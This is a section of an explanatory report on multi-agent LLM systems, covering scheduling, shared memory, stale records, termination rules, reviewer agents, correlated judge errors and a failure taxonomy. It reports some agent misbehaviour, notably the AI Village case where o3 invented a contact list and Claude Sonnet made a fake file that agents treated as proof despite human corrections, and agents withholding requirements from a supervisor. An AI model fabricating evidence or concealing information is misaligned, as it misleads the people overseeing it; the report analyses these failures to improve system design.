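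2. The reviewer multiplies by 200, gets $210,000 and rejects the draft for exceeding the $200,000 ceiling.
3. The graph returns the draft to the analyst, which cannot search the web and has no cheaper model on its list.
4. The analyst recommends another laptop from the list, the reviewer rejects that one too, and the two continue until they reach a limit on the number of rounds.

The agents and the scheduler all worked as designed, but the developer did not foresee that a rejection might call for more research. Adding an edge from the reviewer to the researcher would fix the problem, but someone has to notice it first.

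With a Magentic manager, the first two steps could be the same. The manager then reads the rejection, sees that no laptop on the list fits the budget, and tells the researcher to look for models under $1,000, without anyone having had to anticipate the problem. The analyst and the reviewer act next, and the purchase goes ahead.

On another run, the same manager might send the draft back to the analyst twice before calling the researcher. Worse, it might treat the request as complete once the analyst has made a recommendation, and skip the reviewer. The graph cannot skip the reviewer, because its only route to the end passes through that step. Since the review protects $200,000, this is a strong argument for setting the route in code.

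Scheduling by a model also costs more. If nothing goes wrong, each of the three agents runs once under either method, and the graph adds no model calls of its own. The manager might add seven: one to record the facts, one to write the plan, four to fill in the progress ledger (before each agent and once at the end) and one to write the final answer. CrewAI advertises its hierarchical process as "optimizing token usage" (tokens are the units of text by which providers charge), but it gives no figures, and a manager that reads and reviews everyone's work uses tokens that a fixed list does not.

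The extra calls can be worthwhile on longer jobs, where one good change of plan may prevent many wasted steps. Fourney and colleagues found that Magentic-One compared better with competing systems on hard tasks than on easy ones. They suspect that its overhead helps with long tasks but creates more opportunities for error on short ones.

Buying laptops is a short task with a known procedure, so the firm should probably start with the graph and add the missing edge. If the research stage proves unpredictable, the firm could put a manager in charge of only the researcher and analyst, and keep the reviewer's approval as a fixed step before any order.

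### What every scheduler needs

Whether code or a model makes the choice, a scheduler needs a list of the agents, a way to call each one, and the authority to order the calls. The developer gives a Magentic manager the list, with a description of each specialist, and the manager can choose only from that list. The framework lets the manager call each agent through a function that takes a message and returns a result.

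The authority to decide which agent acts next is easy to overlook because the developer's program has it automatically. AutoGen's agents reply only because the program runs their reply functions whenever messages arrive, even though they seem to manage without a scheduler. MetaGPT's architect likewise starts work only because the program starts it. None of these agents can decline a turn, attend to another customer first or take a turn the rules do not allow.

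The firm can add a supplier's sales agent to its list and, if the supplier provides an address, send it a request for a quote. But the supplier decides whether and when the agent answers. In a Microsoft workflow, where each superstep waits for every executor to finish, one slow supplier would hold up all the other branches unless the firm set its own time limit.

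## Messages, shared context and memory

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Each time an agent takes a turn, the program must send the model all the text it needs, called the agent's context, including the role prompt, the task and whatever the other agents have produced. If an agent seems to remember an earlier message, the program has sent that message again. So a developer can control what information each agent has by choosing what goes into its context.

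### Conversations that every agent reads

Each AutoGen agent keeps a record of the messages it has sent and received. In a group chat, the manager broadcasts messages so that every agent has the whole conversation. According to Microsoft, its Agent Framework does the same, though the agents keep separate sessions because different types of agent may store their history differently.

Broadcasting is simple because the developer doesn't have to predict which agent will need which fact, but it can send facts to agents that shouldn't have them. In the laptop team, the researcher's prompt omits the $200,000 ceiling so that suppliers don't learn it. If messages are broadcast, the reviewer's first rejection of an overpriced draft could reveal the ceiling to the researcher anyway.

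Broadcasting also becomes expensive in long conversations. Suppose that n agents take T turns in total, one at a time, and that each message is m tokens long. Before turn t, the conversation contains t − 1 messages, so the next speaker has to read m(t − 1) tokens. Leaving aside the role prompts and the original request, the total over all turns is:

m × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (T − 1)) = m × T(T − 1) / 2

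The amount of reading therefore grows roughly with the square of T, while the amount of writing grows only in proportion to T. With messages of 500 tokens:

| Turns | Tokens written | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,000 | 22,500 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| 40 | 20,000 | 390,000 |

The formula omits the number of agents because only the speaker's model processes the conversation on each turn. But larger teams usually take more turns. If each of n agents speaks r times, then T = nr, and doubling the team roughly quadruples the amount of text processed. A manager that uses a language model to pick each speaker also has to process the conversation every time, which about doubles the total. Many providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed, but the bill still grows quadratically.

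### Subscriptions and summaries

MetaGPT avoids most of this rereading because each role subscribes to only certain kinds of document in the shared message pool. Hong and colleagues chose subscriptions partly because they expected agents to suffer from "information overload" if they received everything. Each message has a label naming the type of action that produced it, and the program uses this label to match messages to subscribers. In an example from DeepWisdom's documentation, one agent publishes ten subtasks under the label of its own action, and a second agent receives them because it subscribes to that label.

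If each agent reads a fixed number k of messages on its turn, each m tokens long, the total over T turns is m × k × T tokens. With two 500-token messages per turn, 40 turns require 40,000 tokens of reading, compared with 390,000 if agents read all earlier messages on every turn.

The disadvantage is that an agent can miss a fact it needs. Suppose the laptop researcher publishes a separate note that a manufacturer is about to discontinue one of the models. If the analyst subscribes only to product lists, it will not receive the note, whereas a broadcast would have delivered it.

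Summaries involve a similar trade-off. In AG2, the AutoGen fork, a developer can run several chats in a row. AG2 clears the manager's history between them by default, and the next chat starts from the last message or a summary. In an example in AG2's *GroupChat*, the first chat turns the number 3 into 13 and the second starts from 13, without the intermediate steps. The result is enough for arithmetic, but a summary that gives a laptop's price as $950 might leave out that the offer expires on Friday, and the agents in the next chat would have no way to notice the omission.

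### Free text and structured handoffs

A message can reach the right agent and still lack something the agent needs. Reid and colleagues illustrate this with a contractor who is going to a conference in Sydney and asks a company chatbot for a flight and two nights in a nearby hotel. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent.

In the first version of the example, the chatbot writes an accurate sentence about the trip but omits the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, as most travellers are, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

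In the second version, the chatbot has to fill in a form with fixed fields:

```
departure_airport: null
destination: Sydney
depart_date: (the date of travel)
cabin_class: null
```

The booking agent finds two fields marked "null", meaning empty, so it stops and asks the chatbot to get the missing details from the contractor. This is a structured handoff, in which agents pass work in a fixed set of fields instead of free text. The form lets a simple program detect when a fact is missing, without making either agent more intelligent.

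The example is an illustration, not an experiment, and Reid and colleagues acknowledge that the first system may seem badly designed. The form works only if the chatbot leaves unknown fields empty. If it guesses that the contractor will leave from head office, the form will look complete and the booking agent will buy the same wrong ticket. The laptop researcher's instruction to write "not found" instead of guessing is meant to prevent this kind of error, but the agent may not follow it.

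Free text is better for details that the developer did not foresee. A contractor who needs a wheelchair-accessible room can say so in a sentence, even if the form has no field for it. The developer can add a notes field, but this brings back some of the ambiguity. Hong and colleagues chose fixed formats anyway, and compared free text to the children's game of telephone.

### Memory between runs

CrewAI can store facts from one run and use them in the next. Earlier versions had separate short-term, long-term, entity and external memories, but a single system has replaced them, according to CrewAI's *Memory*, a page in the current documentation. When a developer turns it on for a crew, the program does the following for each task:

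1. It searches the memory for relevant records and adds them to the agent's prompt.
2. It runs the agent on the task.
3. It uses a language model to split the output into separate facts.
4. It stores these facts, by default in a folder on the same computer.

The search in step 1 ranks records by a score:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.3 × recency + 0.2 × importance

Each component ranges from 0 to 1. Similarity measures how close a record is in meaning to the search, and recency halves every 30 days. With the default weights, which the developer can change, an old fact can outrank a new one. Before importance is added, a month-old laptop price with a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.60, while today's price scores 0.55 if its wording gives it a similarity of 0.5.

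CrewAI partly addresses the problem of outdated records. When a new fact closely resembles a stored one, a language model decides whether to keep, update or delete the old record. This can remove an outdated price, but the model can also erase a correct one by mistake.

All the agents in a crew share this memory unless the developer gives an agent its own. The developer can also confine an agent to one branch of the memory or give it read-only access. An agent with read-only access that tries to write gets an error.

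### Checkpoints

Microsoft Agent Framework can save state in a checkpoint after each superstep, but the developer has to supply the storage. According to Microsoft, each checkpoint contains the state of every executor, the messages waiting for the next superstep, any pending requests and responses, and shared state. The program can return to a checkpoint within the same run or load it into a new run. Developers who write their own executors also have to write code to save and restore those executors' data, or the checkpoint will omit it.

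Checkpoints are useful when a run has to wait for a person. The laptop firm could pause its run until a manager approves the purchase, then continue a week later without repeating the research. But the agents would use last week's prices unless the developer added a step to check them again.

### Outdated and false records

A shared store can contain both an old document and its replacement. Christopher Meiklejohn's *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 3* (2026) criticises MetaGPT's pool because "nobody tracks causality", meaning that the pool does not record which message depended on which. MetaGPT's labels identify the kind of action that produced a message, but not which versions of other documents the agent had read. Meiklejohn contrasts the pool with Riak, a database that uses sets of counters called version vectors to show whether one version of a record came after another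 or whether two writers changed the record independently. Meiklejohn adds that nothing in MetaGPT would stop two agents from overwriting each other's work on the same file.

*S-Bus* (2026) makes a related criticism, that AutoGen, CrewAI and LangGraph (another agent framework) have no rules about which agent owns a piece of shared state and may change it. CrewAI's read-only access partly addresses this, since a developer can use it to let only one agent write to a branch.

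MetaGPT's fixed sequence of work mostly hides the problem. Each document has one author, and other agents normally wait until it is finished. The trouble starts when an agent revises a document that others have already used, as could happen in the laptop team:

1. The researcher publishes a list on which the cheapest suitable laptop, model A, costs $950.
2. The analyst reads the list and starts its comparison.
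3. The researcher finds model B, which is just as good and costs $900, and publishes a revised list.
4. The analyst still has the first list in its context and recommends model A.
5. The reviewer checks the draft against the revised list. Model A's figures have not changed and the total is $190,000, so it approves the draft.

The firm pays $10,000 more than it needed to, although every figure in the draft is correct and the reviewer has followed its instructions.

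The analyst's mistake is common in tests that create this situation on purpose. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, gave agents 40 questions whose answers were in a set of files. They altered a fact in the files, let the agent read it, and then restored the original. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the correct final answer to only 20 of the questions, GLM 5.2 to 15 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to 24. All three answered all 40 correctly when the files stayed the same.

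A notice that a file had changed raised the scores to 26, 23 and 31. Success depended on whether the agent then reread the file. GLM 5.2 was correct in 17 of the 18 cases where it did, but in only 6 of the other 22.

Liu and colleagues got better results by changing the agent's context directly. Their program, Concord, records which file each passage came from. If the file changes, Concord corrects the passage or removes it and makes the agent read the file again. With Concord, all three models answered all 40 questions correctly and used fewer tokens than without it. The test was small and forced a change on every task, so it doesn't measure how often agents encounter outdated files in practice. Concord also doesn't correct summaries, plans or decisions an agent has already derived from an outdated passage, such as the analyst's recommendation.

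*Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) addresses that remaining problem by distinguishing three versions of any input to a plan: the one used to make the plan (F), the one held by the agent about to act (C), and the current one (H). In the laptop example, F is the first list, while C and H are both the revised list. Checking whether the reviewer's information is up to date means comparing C with H, which match. Comparing F with H would show that the recommendation was based on an outdated list.

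Their system, PlanFence, makes this comparison possible by storing each plan with links to the exact versions of its inputs. Before an important action, it requests the current versions and, if any have changed, a new plan. Chen, Wang and Brinton tested it on 30 runs with five agents each, changing a requirement after the plan was complete. PlanFence completed all 30 tasks correctly, as did a central store that kept the same links. A system that checked only for up-to-date information acted on the old plan every time.

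That last result was almost inevitable, because the system fetched the new requirement only after it had chosen its action. A fairer variant fetched it beforehand and adapted its first action in 28 of the 30 runs. It still completed none of the tasks, because updating one agent did not stop a later agent with outdated information from undoing the correct action.

The firm could instead announce every change to every agent. In simulations with recorded mobile-network delays, the time spent on announcements rose from 52 to 1,196 milliseconds per action as changes became 64 times more frequent. PlanFence took between 143 and 237 milliseconds at every rate of change. Announcements took less time only when changes were rare. A list of laptops probably changes rarely, so either method would suit the firm.

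Some records are false from the start. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested an exported mailing list, and the other agents treated it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, even though humans repeatedly told them it was not real.

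Reid and colleagues suggest labelling every shared file with its creator and the evidence behind it. CrewAI already lets developers attach a source to each memory. A label naming Claude Sonnet as the creator would at least have shown that the file was not an export from a mailing system.

### Who can read and write the store

All of these methods assume that one party operates the storage that the agents can read from and usually write to. That party can add a message to any agent's context, restrict what an agent reads, correct a record or return the whole team to an earlier state.

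The safeguards also depend on this arrangement. Microsoft instructs developers to treat checkpoint storage as "trusted, private infrastructure" and never to load a checkpoint that someone may have tampered with. CrewAI can mark a memory as private to one source, but the code that searches the memory supplies the source's name and can request every private record. The private label prevents accidents within one developer's program, but it would not stop an outsider who could write their own searches. PlanFence does not need a shared store, but it assumes that the agents responsible for each piece of information report its current version honestly.

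These assumptions do not hold for a supplier's sales agent. The firm has good reason not to let it write to the pool, where the analyst might mistake its claims for the researcher's findings, and the supplier has good reason not to open its price records to the firm. The two companies' agents can still exchange messages, but neither company can correct what the other's agent has stored. If the firm returns its run to Tuesday's checkpoint, its own agents lose their record of Wednesday, but the sales agent keeps its copy of Wednesday's messages. The supplier may then expect the firm to honour an offer that is no longer in the researcher's context.

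## Checking results and deciding when to stop

A language model will answer any message a program sends it, so a team of agents can keep exchanging messages long after the job is finished. The developer has to supply a termination condition, a rule that ends the run. Some rules depend on the quality of the work and others only on how long the agents have been running. Most frameworks combine both kinds.

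### Who ends the run

| Framework | The work ends when | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | the assistant replies "TERMINATE" | the assistant's own model |
| AutoGen | the agents reach the cap on automatic replies | a counter in the program |
| MetaGPT | the engineer's tests pass, or three retries have failed | a program that runs the tests |
| CrewAI | the output passes a check, if the developer has set one | a Python function or a language model |
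| CrewAI | the agent has taken 20 steps, or an optional time limit expires | a counter or clock in the program |
| AgentVerse, whole task | the result meets the goal | an evaluator, either an agent or a person |
| AgentVerse, discussion | the reviewers agree, or the fixed number of rounds runs out | the reviewers or a counter |

In the first row, the agent that did the work also declares it complete, and the program only checks for the word that signals completion. AgentVerse leaves that decision to a separate evaluator. If the evaluator rejects the result, the cycle starts again from recruitment.

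CrewAI leaves the choice of judge to the developer. According to CrewAI's *Tasks*, the developer can attach a "guardrail" to a task, which works as follows:

1. The agent finishes its task.
2. The guardrail accepts the output, or rejects it with a written reason.
3. After a rejection, the agent gets the reason and tries again, up to three times by default.

The guardrail can be a function or a plain-English sentence that the agent's own language model applies. One sample sentence limits a blog post to under 200 words, although the same page includes a function that counts the words exactly. A developer can also have a person review the final answer, but this is off by default.

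A step limit does not measure the quality of an agent's work. When a CrewAI agent reaches its limit, its best answer so far goes to the next agent like any other answer. The fields CrewAI lists for a task's output include the text, the agent's name and its messages, but none shows whether a limit cut the work short. If an agent researching laptops ran out of steps after finding two models, the analyst agent could mistake those two for the whole market.

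The rule also stops only the agents the program runs. If the program reaches the cap while the researcher is asking a supplier for a quote, the supplier's sales agent may keep sending messages or holding 200 laptops for an order that nobody is preparing.

### Stopping too early and failing to stop

Chen and colleagues gave an agent ten tasks that each required at least two tools. It completed only three. In six of the seven failures, it missed at least one requirement and stopped too early. An AgentVerse group completed nine. The group had an evaluator that compared the result with the request, but it also had more agents, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the evaluator.

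The opposite error is failing to stop. Hong and colleagues list the "infinite loop of message" among the known problems of agents that converse. Wu and colleagues found that their agents sometimes got stuck repeating the same mistake in ALFWorld, a text-based game of household chores. They added a third agent that stepped in at the first signs of repetition with a piece of common sense, such as that you must find and take an object before you can examine it. Such a hint can rescue a run that a counter would only end, and with the third agent, performance on 134 tasks rose by 15% on average.

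A cap trades one error for the other, since a low one interrupts work that was going well and a high one pays for loops. Retries have a less obvious cost. Suppose that 60% of the laptop analyst's drafts are right, and that the reviewer approves 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Suppose also, generously, that every retry is a fresh draft with the same chances:

| | One attempt | One attempt and three retries |
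|---|---|---|
| Right draft approved | 54% | 81% |
| Wrong draft approved | 12% | 18% |
| Nothing approved | 34% | 1% |

Retries let many runs succeed that would otherwise fail, but they also give the reviewer more chances to approve a wrong draft. In both columns, about 82% of approved drafts are correct. More retries can't raise that figure, which would take better drafts or a better check.

### Checking by running the work

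In the first versions of MetaGPT, agents reviewed code by reading it, and Hong and colleagues found that they overlooked errors because the reviewing model hallucinated. They added a step that they call executable feedback:

1. The engineer writes code from the requirements document and the design.
2. It writes unit tests for the code and runs them.
3. If a test fails, it compares the error with the requirements, the design and the existing code, then corrects the code.
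4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the tests pass or it has used three retries.

This raised the share of tasks solved by 4.2 percentage points on HumanEval (about seven more tasks out of 164) and by 5.4 points on MBPP, another set of short Python tasks (about 23 more out of 427). On seven larger software projects, the average number of manual corrections fell from 2.25 to 0.83. The agents used 27% more tokens, which a developer would probably accept in exchange for fewer corrections.

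However, the engineer writes both the code and the tests. If it misunderstands the request, it can write a wrong program and a test that the program passes. Running the code will reliably expose a crash, but it will expose a misunderstanding only if someone else wrote the test.

These results are also from 2023. HumanEval now leaves little room for improvement, as RoleFlow's score of 95.7 showed, so the scores are more dated than the principle behind them. Reid and colleagues attribute agents' success in software to checkable output, which also gives developers a good training signal. They contrast this with law, where a qualified practitioner has to assess the result, and with long-range planning, where there is no correct answer to compare a plan with. The best check is therefore available mostly in software, where agents already perform best.

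Some non-software tasks have parts that a program can check. Wu and colleagues built a chess game in which a "board agent" tested every move against the standard rules and made the player try again after an illegal one. When they replaced the board agent with a prompt telling the players to make only legal moves, illegal moves disrupted the games. For the laptop team, a program could reopen the web page the researcher cited and look for the price.

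Running model-written code carries its own risk. CrewAI has deprecated its built-in code execution and removed the tool behind it. It now directs developers to separate services that run code in isolation.

### Checking with another agent

When no program can test the work, a second agent usually reads it instead. Wu and colleagues measured the benefit of this in their supply-chain system, where the Safeguard agent inspects code before the Commander runs it. They wrote 100 coding tasks, half safe and half unsafe, and compared the separate Safeguard with a single agent that both wrote the code and judged its safety.

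They scored the two arrangements with F1, which combines two measures. Precision (P) is the share of flagged tasks that really are unsafe, and recall (R) is the share of unsafe tasks that the agent flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If 50 of 100 tasks are unsafe and an agent flags 40 tasks, 36 of them correctly, its precision is 0.90, its recall is 0.72 and its F1 is 0.80. An agent that flagged all 100 would have perfect recall, but its precision would be only 0.50 and its F1 0.67.

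The separate Safeguard raised F1 by 35% with GPT-3.5 and by 8% with GPT-4. Each comparison kept the model the same, so the gain came from giving the judgement to an agent with no other job. The gain was much smaller with the better model, so current models may gain even less.

A second agent can also introduce errors. When Chen and colleagues tested groups of GPT-3.5 agents on maths problems, about 10% of the errors occurred because an agent with the right answer changed it after another agent's mistaken criticism. They did not see this with GPT-4, although the GPT-4 group still scored slightly lower than a single agent (95.2 against 96.0).

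*OrgAgent* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) organises agents like a company, with one layer for planning, one for drafting and review, and one for the final output. A reviewer decides whether a draft needs revision, and a "compliance officer" checks only its format. This hierarchy beat a flat team on two of three benchmarks with all three models tested, and results on the third benchmark were mixed. The flat team had the same reviewer and compliance officer, so the comparison measures the effect of how the agents were organised, not of checking. With GPT-5 mini on MuSiQue, the flat team scored 50.3 and a single agent with no reviewer scored 51.3, so adding a reviewer doesn't guarantee a better answer.

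### Checkers that make the same mistakes

A second reviewer is most useful if it catches what the first one misses. Two agents built on one model were trained on the same text, so they probably share many of its gaps. If the model has wrongly learned that a certain laptop can drive two external monitors, the analyst may recommend the laptop for that reason, and the reviewer will miss the error because a new role prompt does not correct it. The Safeguard could still help because some errors come from divided attention, and a fresh look can fix those.

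*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how much models' errors overlap when they judge which of two answers is better. It used error correlation, which is 0 if two judges' mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. Two judges trained from the same Qwen model, differing only in the random seed, had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. When one model was given two different prompts, the errors of its two versions were slightly less correlated than those of different models on one dataset and clearly more correlated on another.

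Using a different model to check results helps less than one might hope, because models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 of the models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a larger leaderboard of 349 models, whose questions mostly have ten options, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Being from the same company added only two percentage points to the agreement on Helm and about seven on the larger leaderboard. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies.

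*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer, partly because of flaws in the test. Such cases are too few to account for the overall pattern of agreement.

Suppose a developer has two models answer every question separately and accepts an answer only if they match. The Helm averages imply that each model is wrong on about 29% of questions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 8% of questions and would give the same wrong answer on about 3%. The averages from Kim and colleagues imply that these figures are roughly 16% and 10%. A developer who assumed independence would expect 5% of the matching answers to be wrong, but the real share would be about 14%, which is still half the error rate of one model.

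A similar calculation works for reviewers that only approve or reject. If each reviewer misses a share e of faulty drafts and their errors have correlation ρ, then:

share missed by both = e² + ρ × e(1 − e)

The first term is the answer under independence, and the second is the cost of shared mistakes. With e = 0.08, one reviewer misses 80 faulty drafts in every 1,000, and two reviewers miss the following:

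| Error correlation | Faulty drafts missed by both, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 6 |
| 0.21 | 22 |
| 0.39 | 35 |
| 0.56 | 48 |
| 1 (identical) | 80 |

The middle values in the table are measurements from Hossain and colleagues, who found an average of 0.21 among ten judges built from five small open-weight models, and 0.56 among GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Those three were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The judges were choosing the better of two answers, which is a different task from finding a fault in a purchase recommendation, so the table is only an illustration.

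The value of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Kohli had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. A standard formula converts n correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

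For the nine models, this gives 2.2. Adding more similar judges can't raise the result above 1/ρ, about 2.6. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if the judges' errors were independent. On Kohli's three datasets, the best single judge did about as well as the panel or better. Some of the answers counted as errors concern sentences that people disagree about, but the difficulty of the items explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall.

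Buying the second model from another company helps little. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, leading models from different providers were about as correlated as Google's Gemini models were with one another. Separate ownership doesn't guarantee different models either, since a supplier's sales agent may run on the same model as the firm's reviewer. Pairing a leading model with a small open-weight one lowered the correlation to 0.07. But small models make many more mistakes, and on one dataset a mixed panel of eleven models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. The mixed panel did better on a second dataset.

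The laptop firm would therefore gain more from a check that doesn't depend on a model's judgment, such as the second look at the web page, than from another reviewer. If it still wants two reviewers, it could first test them by planting one error in each of 100 drafts and counting how many both miss. If each misses about eight and their misses are independent, the expected number of shared misses is less than one. Four or five shared misses would mean that the second reviewer tends to miss the same errors as the first.

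## How these systems fail

To find out why a run failed, a developer can read its trace, the record of every message and action from the request to the last reply. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, including MetaGPT, AG2 and Magentic-One, and sorted the failures into 14 kinds. The agents ran on GPT-4o and other models that are now old.

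### Fourteen failure modes

Annotators built the list from the traces rather than from a prior theory. They read about 150 traces, wrote down every fault they noticed, and compared notes until they found no new kinds. Three of them then labelled the same traces separately, discussed their disagreements, revised the definitions and tried again on new traces.

Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

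κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators each mark a failure as present in 30% of traces. If they marked traces at random, they would agree 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). If they agree on 95% of traces, kappa is (0.95 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.88. This is high, since 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

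That figure applies to people labelling a small sample after they had agreed on the definitions. For the full set, Cemri and colleagues had a language model assign the labels, and its kappa against the human labels was 0.77. The shares below therefore include some of the model's labelling errors.

| Category | Failure mode | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating steps already completed | 15.7% |
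| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Acting differently from one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting a conversation without reason | 2.2% |
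| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Verification (23.5%) | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Checking partly or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Ending too early | 6.2% |

ChatDev, a framework that imitates a software company, provides an example of the first category. A user asked for a two-player chess game that accepts moves in standard notation, such as "Qd4". The agents disobeyed this specification and built a game that takes the coordinates of two squares instead.

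One example of misalignment comes from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. A supervisor agent told a phone agent to log in with an email address as the username. The phone agent read in the documentation that the username had to be a phone number, but it tried the email address anyway without telling the supervisor. After several failed logins, the supervisor marked the task as failed. The phone agent could have prevented this by telling the supervisor about the requirement.

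Verification failed in another ChatDev chess program. The reviewing agent checked that the code compiled but did not run the game or test it against the rules of chess, so a buggy program passed. AutoGen's board agent tested every move and would have caught an illegal one.

The category names in Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy are a little misleading, because the taxonomy covers failures that occur in teams, whether or not teamwork causes them. The largest item under misalignment between agents is an agent reasoning correctly and then doing something else, which is a problem within a single agent. An agent working alone can also repeat steps or lose track of the task. Withholding information from another agent and ignoring another agent's input do require a team, but together they make up less than 3% of the failures.

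### Shares and failure rates

The percentages show each category's share of failures, not how often systems fail. Suppose one laptop-buying team has 25 failures in 1,000 runs and another has 750. If system design causes 11 of the first team's failures and 330 of the second's, its share is 44% for both, but only the first team is reliable enough to use.

Cemri and colleagues also report high failure rates for six systems. AG2 failed on 41% of a set of maths problems, and Magentic-One on 62% of GAIA's questions. HyperAgent, a team of coding agents, failed to fix 74.7% of the software bugs in SWE-bench Lite. The AppWorld agents failed on 86.7% of their tasks, and MetaGPT and ChatDev fell between these extremes. Most of the systems were given different tests, so the figures don't show which is best.

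*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) opens by stating that multi-agent LLM systems "fail in production" at rates between 41% and 87%, citing Cemri and colleagues. But those rates come from benchmarks, which researchers choose partly because they are difficult, and do not directly show how often a company's purchasing or support agents fail.

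### What the repairs achieved

If faulty design causes many failures, a developer should be able to fix some of them without changing the model. Cemri and colleagues tried this on two systems, first with better prompts and then with a different control structure.

In ChatDev, the new prompts allowed only the senior agent to end a discussion, because junior agents had been ending discussions before dealing with all the requirements. The new structure replaced a one-way sequence with a loop that sent work back for revision until the agent acting as chief technology officer accepted it or the loop reached the maximum number of rounds.

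In AG2, which was solving school maths problems, the improved prompt added a verification step. The new structure split the work among an agent that reasoned, an agent that wrote and ran code, and a verifier. Only the verifier could end the run.

| System and test | Original | Better prompts | New structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, small programs | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, HumanEval | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
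| AG2 with GPT-4, school maths | 84.8% | 89.8% | 85.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, school maths | 84.3% | 89.0% | 88.8% |

The largest gain, 15.6 percentage points, amounted to only five more programs in a test of 32. ChatDev went from 8 successes to 13, so it still failed on most of them. On HumanEval, the same restructuring gained about three tasks out of 164. For AG2, a paragraph in a prompt worked at least as well as reorganising the team, and with GPT-4 the reorganisation barely improved the results.

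A developer should probably try changing the prompt first, since that takes little effort. But these repairs were fairly obvious responses to faults the researchers had already found by reading traces, and they left a good deal unfixed.

### Whether better models are enough

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models alone will not remove these failures, and that teams of agents need better organisation, much as a company of competent people can fail because of how it is run. The repairs give this only partial support. They show that a better design helps a given model, but a better model might not have needed the help. For example, a stronger model might well have kept to the chess notation under ChatDev's original prompts.

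Some failures clearly depend on the model. *MASLab* (2025) analyses AgentVerse's errors with Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. AgentVerse's recruiter must list a set number of experts in an exact format, and when the model gets the format wrong, the run can end without an answer. Format errors made up 53% of all errors on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, and 57% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The paper presents this as an outlier. Current models follow formats far more reliably, so upgrading the model would probably eliminate most of these errors without changing the design of the agent team.

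Other failures arise because an agent lacks information, and the conjecture holds up better for these. When Liu, Fang and Qian tested models with outdated files, even 2026 models often answered wrongly until a program corrected their contexts. A more capable supervisor would not have known the right username format either, unless it read the documentation itself or asked.

A proper test would repeat the original analysis with 2026 models on the same tasks. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov come closer to this than most, though their study is not a replication. They had Claude Opus 4.6 forecast the outcomes of 100 prediction markets under five ways of coordinating agents, with the same tools and prompt template and with web search turned off. They had predicted how each arrangement would affect how closely the stated probabilities matched the frequency of events, and how well the forecasts separated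 events that happened from those that did not.

Three of the five predictions came out in the expected direction. The arrangement that made agents reach consensus differed from the others in an exploratory analysis, but no pairwise difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. So coordination may still matter with a strong model, but 100 questions were too few to establish how much. Because the study measured forecasts, it also can't show whether the 14 failure modes have become rarer.

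The conjecture is probably right in its modest form, that some failures will persist even with better models. The shares in the 2025 table are a poor guide to which failures will persist, because better models will have removed some kinds much faster than others.

### Mistakes at the first step

The order in which agents work affects how much damage an error does. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) ran three agents in sequence on 673 multiple-choice questions. A planner proposed an answer, an executor answered after seeing the planner's proposal, and a critic gave the final answer after seeing both. Barrak assigned GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to these roles in eight different ways, and recorded the answer at every stage to see whether each agent had corrected a wrong answer or replaced a right one with a wrong one.

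Barrak found that the planner's error rate was the strongest predictor of failure. On AGIEval, a set of standardised exam questions, GPT-4o was wrong 40.5% of the time as planner, Claude 13.4% and Gemini 7.4%.

However, the method overstates the planner's responsibility. It attributes every wrong final answer to the planner unless a later agent replaced a right answer with a wrong one. If a question is too hard for all three agents, the method attributes the error to the planner only because it went first.

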